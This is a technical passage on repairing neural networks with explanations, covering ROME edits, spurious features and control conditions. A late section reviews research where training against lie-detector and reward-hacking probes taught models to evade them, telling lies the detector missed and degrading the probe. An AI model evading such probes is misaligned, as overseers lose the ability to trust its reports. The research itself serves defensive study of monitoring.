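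Accuracy on these tests is also weak evidence of where a network looks. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured whether each answer relied on relevant objects. By their measure, about 72% of UpDn's correct answers on VQA-CPv2 did not rely on them. They then built a test that is hard to pass without using those objects. It changes an object in the network's input, such as a cat into a dog, and asks the same question again. UpDn's accuracy on this test was 16.3%, and it rose to 64.4% after training on data with the missing objects inserted.

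### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

Edits inside a network raise the same doubt. ROME changes a single fact in a language model by rewriting the weights of one layer, much like the layer edit that removed the effect of coloured patches in skin photographs. ROME's developers chose the layer with causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that choice explains why ROME works.

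Causal tracing runs the model several times. In one example, the model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the activations that a few neighbouring layers had on the clean prompt. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

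(*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(clean) − *p*(noisy))

If copying the activations raised the probability to 0.6, for example, the effect would be 0.599/0.922, or 0.65.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

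Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them.

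The relationship is weak partly because ROME's success varied little, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That cannot be the whole explanation, because tracing also helped little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in those tests on average, leaving much of it unexplained, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task that closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

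They conclude that, on average, tracing correctly identified the last word of the subject ("Needle") as the place in the sentence to edit, but failed to show which layer was best for a particular fact.

### Why the wrong place can work

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from the others, because each layer adds its output to a running total. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way this can happen, in which an edit opens a pathway that the model does not normally use.

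Suppose a layer has two neurons. Its activation is (2, 0) for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−2, 0) for one about the Colosseum. The first neuron has no effect on later layers, but a positive value on the second makes the model more likely to answer "Paris". In normal use the second neuron is always 0, so this layer doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1). Moving the Colosseum's activation in this direction until its position along the diagonal matches the Eiffel Tower's gives (0, 2). The second neuron is now active, and the model's answer moves towards "Paris". The edit has combined a neuron that carries the location with another that affects the output, but the researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal stores the location. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so ROME can succeed in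 a layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

Editing random components can work too. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method that makes a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. The method selects the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones and adds a "truthful" direction to each. This simple edit, however, clearly worked better on the selected heads than on 16 random ones.

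Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five were each enough on their own. The original comparison had favoured the selected heads because the simple edit worked poorly on other heads.

### When the location does matter

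These results suggest that researchers can often skip the search for a location and just test where editing works. Later work supports this for causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success.

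An edit can change a model's answer to a standard prompt and still leave the old fact recoverable. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that methods like causal tracing tend to find the parts of a model that turn a fact into an answer, but that edits should target the earlier layers that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found those layers by training a classifier on each layer's activations and looking for where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three language models to give a different sport.

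They compared editing the lookup layers with editing parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts, random layers of the same type, and the whole model. Most of the localised edits, including the random ones, changed the same number of weights. When they switched to multiple-choice questions about individual athletes, the model gave the new answer over 40% more often after edits to the lookup layers than after the other edits.

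They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the old facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was smaller when the edits changed the sport of every athlete in one sport at once.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They randomly picked 1,200 people from an existing collection of fictional people with e-mail addresses, phone numbers and other details, and divided them into six groups. When a model trained on details from one group, they allowed only a random 5% of its eligible weights to change,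 with a different 5% for each group.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. Existing methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When a simple gradient method was given the true locations, it erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure resisted the attacks. This is strong evidence that the right location can matter. However, an ordinary model may not store facts so neatly, and no current method finds such exact locations.

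### Success without understanding

A successful repair is weak evidence that the explanation behind it was right. In both lines of work, repairs succeeded without even the lowest grade of understanding, which is knowing which part to change. HINT and SCR raised accuracy even when given the wrong image regions, and ROME changed facts by editing layers where tracing found little sign of them.

Whether the explanation caused the improvement may not matter to someone who only needs to change one output. ROME is useful even if its choice of layer was partly lucky. The explanation matters more when the repair has to hold in new conditions. Anyone who believed that HINT had taught networks to look at pictures would have expected it to help on VQAv2 too, but it made performance there worse. In the athlete experiments, edits in different places had similar results on the original prompts but different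 results when the researchers changed the format or retrained the model.

### Control conditions for a repair

Four controls can show what an explanation contributed. Each one should start from the same network and get as much tuning as the real repair.

| Control | If it does as well as the real repair | If it does clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations: give each example the explanation of another | The details of each explanation do not matter | The repair depends on explanations that fit their examples |
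| The same number of random features | Many parts of the network can produce the same change | The chosen features matter, if the random ones had a fair chance |
| A plain regulariser, such as a stronger weight penalty or earlier stopping | The repair may work just by loosening the fit to the training data | The repair does something more specific |
| A standard method with the same labels | The labels are enough, even if the explanation is right | The explanation adds something the labels do not |

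Shuffling preserves general patterns in the explanations, which can be a drawback. If people usually mark the middle of a photograph, shuffled marks still direct the network there, and the control may do well for that reason. Adding a version with fully random marks, as Shrestha and colleagues did, tests whether this is the cause.

The random features should be about as active as the chosen ones. Most features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are inactive on any given input, so deleting 55 of them at random would usually do nothing. Marks and colleagues ran a related control when they compared SHIFT with neurons, keeping the number of deletions the same but changing what they deleted. If the edit needs fitting, the engineer should fit it separately for each random set, or the control will repeat the mistake that Wang and Veitch uncovered. As with random networks, a p-value below 0.05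 takes at least 20 random sets.

A plain regulariser is usually the easiest control to run, and running it would have revealed the problem with HINT and SCR. Changes to training that seem unrelated to the fault should also be tested as controls, such as the larger batches that removed most of the gender bias from Karvonen and colleagues' classifier.

For the last control, an engineer can repair the model with DFR or Group DRO, neither of which uses explanations. Either method must get the same information as the explanation-based repair, including any that the repair gets indirectly. CFKD's lead in the April comparison is hard to interpret because its teacher had extra information.

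The controls are most informative together. Suppose a network detects 55% of melanomas photographed beside a band-aid. An engineer marks the band-aids in the training photographs and penalises the network for using those pixels, and the figure rises to 75%. It rises to only 64% if the engineer shuffles the marks, and to 63% if the engineer uses a stronger weight penalty instead. About 9 of the 20 points would then have come from almost any disturbance to training, and the other 11 would have depended on marking the right pixels.

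The marks also show which photographs contain a band-aid, so the engineer can give those labels to Group DRO. If Group DRO reaches 76%, the explanation was right but the pixel marks were unnecessary, and next time a yes-or-no label for each photograph would be enough. If it reaches only 65%, marking the pixels was worth the extra work.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy. The engineer should report both for every control, and also test each version on new photographs in which band-aids are as common beside harmless lesions as they were in training. If a repair helps only when that pattern is reversed, it may have stopped the network from relying on the pattern without improving its ability to recognize melanomas.

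## What can go wrong after an edit

A repair can pass every control and still make a network worse in a way that nobody measured. Some of these problems appear only in groups of examples the engineer did not check, and others appear only after the data change.

### One spurious feature hides another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two spurious features: the background and an object beside the car. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Both features are misleading in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the training pictures.

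The table shows accuracy when the background, the object or both match the other kind of car. The last three columns are calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large losses.

| Training | Like the training set | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
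| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Correcting only for the background lowered accuracy by 17 points on pictures with an unusual object. An engineer who looked only at the hardest pictures, where both clues mislead, would have seen accuracy rise by 11 points. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set has 500 pictures, so each of the last three columns covers about 125 and the 17-point loss is about 22 pictures.

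Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a linear model. Suppose the car's shape adds 2 to the score for the correct class. The background adds 4 if it is usual and subtracts 4 if it is not, and the object adds or subtracts 3 in the same way. The network is right when the total is above zero.

| Picture | Original network | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
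| Nothing unusual | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual background | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual object | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Both unusual | −5 | −1 | 2 |

In this example, the network gives the object no more weight after the repair than before. It misclassifies pictures with an unusual object because the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

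Deep networks mostly behaved as the model predicts. Alavi trained networks on photographs of birds with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. Removing the influence of the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both influences raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another test, with eight planted features, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead. However, the effects of spurious features do not always add up. *MiMu* (2025) found that a network trained with two of them often performs between networks trained with either one alone.

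Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, listed in the first table, as a remedy. It trains several last layers on top of one shared network, each on pictures with a different change, such as swapped backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which change a new picture most resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The method needs no group labels, but the engineer must already know which features to change.

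Alavi's method, PEEL, also retrains on changed pictures and checks a sample of them for changes that altered the object itself. A version that suggests features based on the network's own mistakes reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, versus 86.9% for DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups. But its available changes were the same background and object swaps that define the benchmark. With changes made by an image generator, it reached only 72.0%, and individual runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.

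To catch this problem, an engineer should compare accuracy before and after the repair for every combination of known features, and repeat the test of adding and removing a feature on those the repair did not target. Small differences should be interpreted with care. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that networks use a Chinese watermark to predict the class "carton", and that training on altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that increase amounts to three pictures.

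### A zero gradient with continued reliance

A network can also satisfy a penalty on its explanations and still use the feature the penalty targets. The penalty that Ross and colleagues put on marked pixels measures only how the output responds to a tiny change in a training image, so the output may still change if a marked pixel changes completely.

In the earlier example with handwritten digits, a grey patch has the value 1 beside a 7 and −1 beside a 3. Suppose a network computes the score *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₂³, where *x*₁ is the digit, *x*₂ is the patch, and a positive score means 7. The gradient with respect to *x*₂ is 3 − 3*x*₂². The table shows what happens when the patch beside a 7 changes and *x*₁ stays at 1.

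| Patch | Score | Gradient for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.375 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | −0.375 | 2.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient is zero at both values that occur in training, so the penalty is zero too. But changing the patch from 1 to −1 makes the network classify the 7 as a 3. A deep network can easily learn a function that is flat at the training examples and steep between them.

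*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this failure in a three-layer network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the irrelevant feature had almost no local effect at any training point, but the boundary between the classes still curved as that feature changed. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary. The paper also proves, for a type of smooth regression, that the output can change with the irrelevant feature even when the gradient for that feature is zero at every training point, unless the whole function is very smooth. Making it that smooth can reduce accuracy.

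Their remedy is to change the marked pixels by larger amounts during training and require the right answer each time. In the example, trying a patch of −1 beside a 7 would expose the fault. The remedy works less well when many pixels are marked. Suppose a regression has one relevant input, equal to the label plus noise with a variance of 1/*K*, and *D* irrelevant inputs that all equal the label. Heo and colleagues show that after training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant one has a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*). If *K* is 100 and the irrelevant inputs are 900 marked pixels, the relevant input has a weight of only 0.1 and the marked pixels together have a weight of 0.9. They therefore recommend combining larger changes with the gradient penalty, and report that the combination cut errors by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

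An acceptable heatmap doesn't prove that the repair worked either. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed that researchers can deliberately train a network to produce a chosen heatmap while its outputs stay about the same. Engineers should therefore judge the repair by changing the feature as much as it varies in real use, with the usual control, rather than by the quantity that the penalty reduced.

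### Removing a feature that carries valid information

The person who marks a feature as irrelevant can be wrong, or right only in some settings. The rat follicles are a debatable case, because Delzer and Bender treated their size as spurious. Follicles get larger as they develop, so size, unlike a watermark added during data collection, should also help to predict the stage in new tissue. It may be the best evidence left when the layers of cells that define the stage are blurred. Ignoring size should help with unusually small growing follicles, but it could cause errors on ordinary ones.

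The X-rays from Mount Sinai raise a similar problem, because the type of scanner revealed whether a patient was on a ward, where the odds of pneumonia were 1.43 times as high as in the emergency department. If an emergency patient had a 50% chance of pneumonia based on how their lungs looked, a ward patient with similar-looking lungs would have about a 59% chance, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent. A doctor could reasonably take that into account. But the ward at another hospital might use the other type of scanner, and then the scanner type would be misleading.

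Even an irrelevant feature can help with hard cases. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted features, such as a coloured tint. The networks could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Removing another planted feature lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on pictures where the only misleading features had already been removed. The networks had been using the remaining features to get the right answer when they could not recognise the animal.

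If an edit removes a useful feature, the network makes more errors on unclear examples, including those where the feature would not have misled it. Before making an edit, an engineer can ask several specialists separately whether the feature could affect the right answer. The engineer can also check, at more than one site, whether the feature still predicts the label among cases with similar accepted evidence.

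If it is unclear whether a model should use an input, a weak penalty on using it is safer than deleting it. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) penalises marked inputs instead of removing them, partly because people's marks may be imprecise. For information such as a patient's ward, a hospital could remove the scanner's influence and enter the ward as a separate input, which it can correct or switch off.

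### The best of many useless edits

An engineer who tries many edits and keeps the one with the best test score will usually see an improvement, even if none of the edits works. Suppose a test set has 500 images, like the one for UrbanCars, and each edit changes whether the network is right on 20 of them. If an edit is useless, each of those 20 changes is equally likely to fix an error or create one.

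An edit that fixes 14 images and breaks 6 adds 8 correct predictions, which raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A useless edit that changes 20 results, each equally likely to be a fix or a break, has a 5.8% chance of doing at least this well, the same as the chance of getting 14 or more heads in 20 coin tosses. If *n* such edits are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.942ⁿ.

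| Useless edits tried | Chance that the best gains at least 1.6 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 50 | 95% |

On 500 new images, the winning edit's expected gain would be zero. If the engineer keeps the winner and starts another round from it, the false gains can accumulate. Worst-group accuracy is even easier to raise by chance. UrbanCars has eight groups, so each has about 62 test images, and a single image changes its group's accuracy by 1.6 points. The earlier comparison with two validation images per group was an extreme case.

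The simplest protection is a second test set that nobody uses until the engineer has chosen an edit. Alavi applies the same rule to PEEL's guarantee about a network's error, which holds only if the data behind it was not used to find the spurious features. Without a second set, the engineer can divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of edits tested. With 20 edits, the threshold is 0.25%, and an edit that changes the results on 20 images would have to fix at least 17 of them.

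A poor control can also make useless edits look important. PEEL tests whether changing a suspected feature moves the network's score more than an irrelevant change does. Its first control was small alterations to the pixels, and 10 of 30 placebo edits passed the test. The placebos were the same kind of change as the real edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebos as the control instead, none passed. Alavi made this correction after the results were known, so new data would test it better.

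### Training on a signal that should be a check

The same danger applies to measurements made inside a model. Researchers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect behaviour such as lying. If they also train the model to lower a probe's score, the score may no longer reliably detect that behaviour.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are (2, 0) when the model lies and (0, 0) when it is honest, and the probe's score is the first neuron's activation. Training can bring the score to zero by making the model honest, or by changing the activations for lies to (0, 2), for which the score is also zero. Critics call training on signals like this score "the most forbidden technique".

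Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, argues for using interpretability to control what a model learns in training. Its example is a text that solves a mathematics problem in the style of a pirate. Training on it makes the model better at mathematics and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the gradient among features, so that an engineer can see what the model would learn from the text and keep only the mathematics. The company concedes that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns to express the style in another way. It recommends methods that give training an easier alternative to learning the style, and it has a commercial interest in their success.

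*goodfire and training on interpretability*, a short forum post, argues that training on any interpretability method eventually degrades it, though its author is unsure whether dividing the gradient avoids this. Goodfire responds by using tools that need little compute during training and keeping different, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that this offers limited protection if all the tools share an assumption about how models represent information.

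Another essay, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends the research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. It argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour and have no basic reason to treat activations differently. Training tends to find the easiest solution, so evading a probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour. A commenter replies that researchers can still check the activations after training on behaviour, but may have nothing left to check after training on activations. The commenter also expects developers to use a helpful method until someone proves that it hides faults.

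The experiments support parts of both positions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated cheap labellers who prefer a lie unless a detector flags it, and used their labels to train models. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, could produce a model that mostly told lies the detector missed. It produced honest models when the detector caught most lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, produced much less lying with realistic detectors.

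In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that training on probes could even help preserve them. They fine-tuned a small language model with DPO, using either a text classifier or probes to choose the less toxic answer in each pair. They then trained new probes on the model's activations. The last column gives the probability that a new probe scores a toxic answer above a harmless one.

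| What chose the answers | Toxic answers | New probes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and one training run, so the differences among the three methods are uncertain. The original probes remained accurate. Wehner and Fritz also trained the model directly on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%. When they passed gradients through a probe to counter this, the share still rose to 35%, and the probe became slightly less accurate.

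Goodfire relies most on a result from *Features as Rewards*. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to correct or retract its false claims, using a probe to reward good corrections. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not lower the probe's score by rearranging the activations it read. Hallucinations fell by 58%, and the probe worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one.

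Most of the 58% came from how the researchers used the model after training. Putting corrections into the text as the model wrote accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves for 13. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might make evasion easier than learning the behaviour.

Goodfire's broadest test so far, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers image classifiers and language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept after training. The original probe stayed mostly reliable if no gradients passed through its score. In a test on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating, gradients did pass through the probe's score.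 The model cheated less, but the original probe became much less reliable.

Fel and colleagues describe three reasons a probe may stop finding a concept. The concept may have moved to another direction, disappeared from the layer, or remained in a nonlinear form. They found the third case in an image network. After either projection or LEACE, a linear probe could no longer find the background, but a probe that used products of activations could. The earlier neuron that was 0 for women and either 1 or −1 for men is a simple example of a nonlinear form.

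In a test on harmful answers, a fixed direction read from a frozen copy of the model reduced harm more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. This supports the defending essay's concern about repeatedly updating a probe during training.

Fitting a new probe requires correctly labelled examples. People can label toxic text and many kinds of cheating from a model's outputs, but they may be unable to label well-hidden deception, where a probe would be most useful. The favourable results therefore justify more experiments, but they do not make a probe used in training a safe final check. An engineer who uses a probe in training should read it from a frozen copy, block gradients through its score, and reserve other probes and labelled examples for testing.

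### What to record and monitor

Whoever maintains the network later needs to know why someone changed it. The record should include:

- the explanation that prompted the edit, and who judged the feature irrelevant and for what use
- every edit the engineer tried, including the failures
- accuracy in every group before and after the edit, with the results of the controls
- which probes and examples played a part in training, and which the engineer kept for testing
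- a copy of the network from before the edit.

Monitoring after deployment should start with how often the feature appears and what it appears with. If a clinic starts putting band-aids on suspicious lesions instead of harmless ones, the edited network's tests no longer match the conditions it is used in. New cameras, scanners or software can also introduce spurious features, so they are a good reason to repeat the search with fresh heatmaps.

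Average accuracy will not show whether the original fault has returned. If one photograph in 500 shows a melanoma beside a band-aid, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two such cases, so the clinic should collect them deliberately. Even with 100 cases, if accuracy on them is 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

Confirmed diagnoses can also make the network look more accurate than it is. If doctors biopsy only the lesions that the network calls suspicious, they will not find the melanomas it misses. A dermatologist needs to examine a random sample of the lesions with band-aids that the network called harmless, and follow up any doubtful ones.
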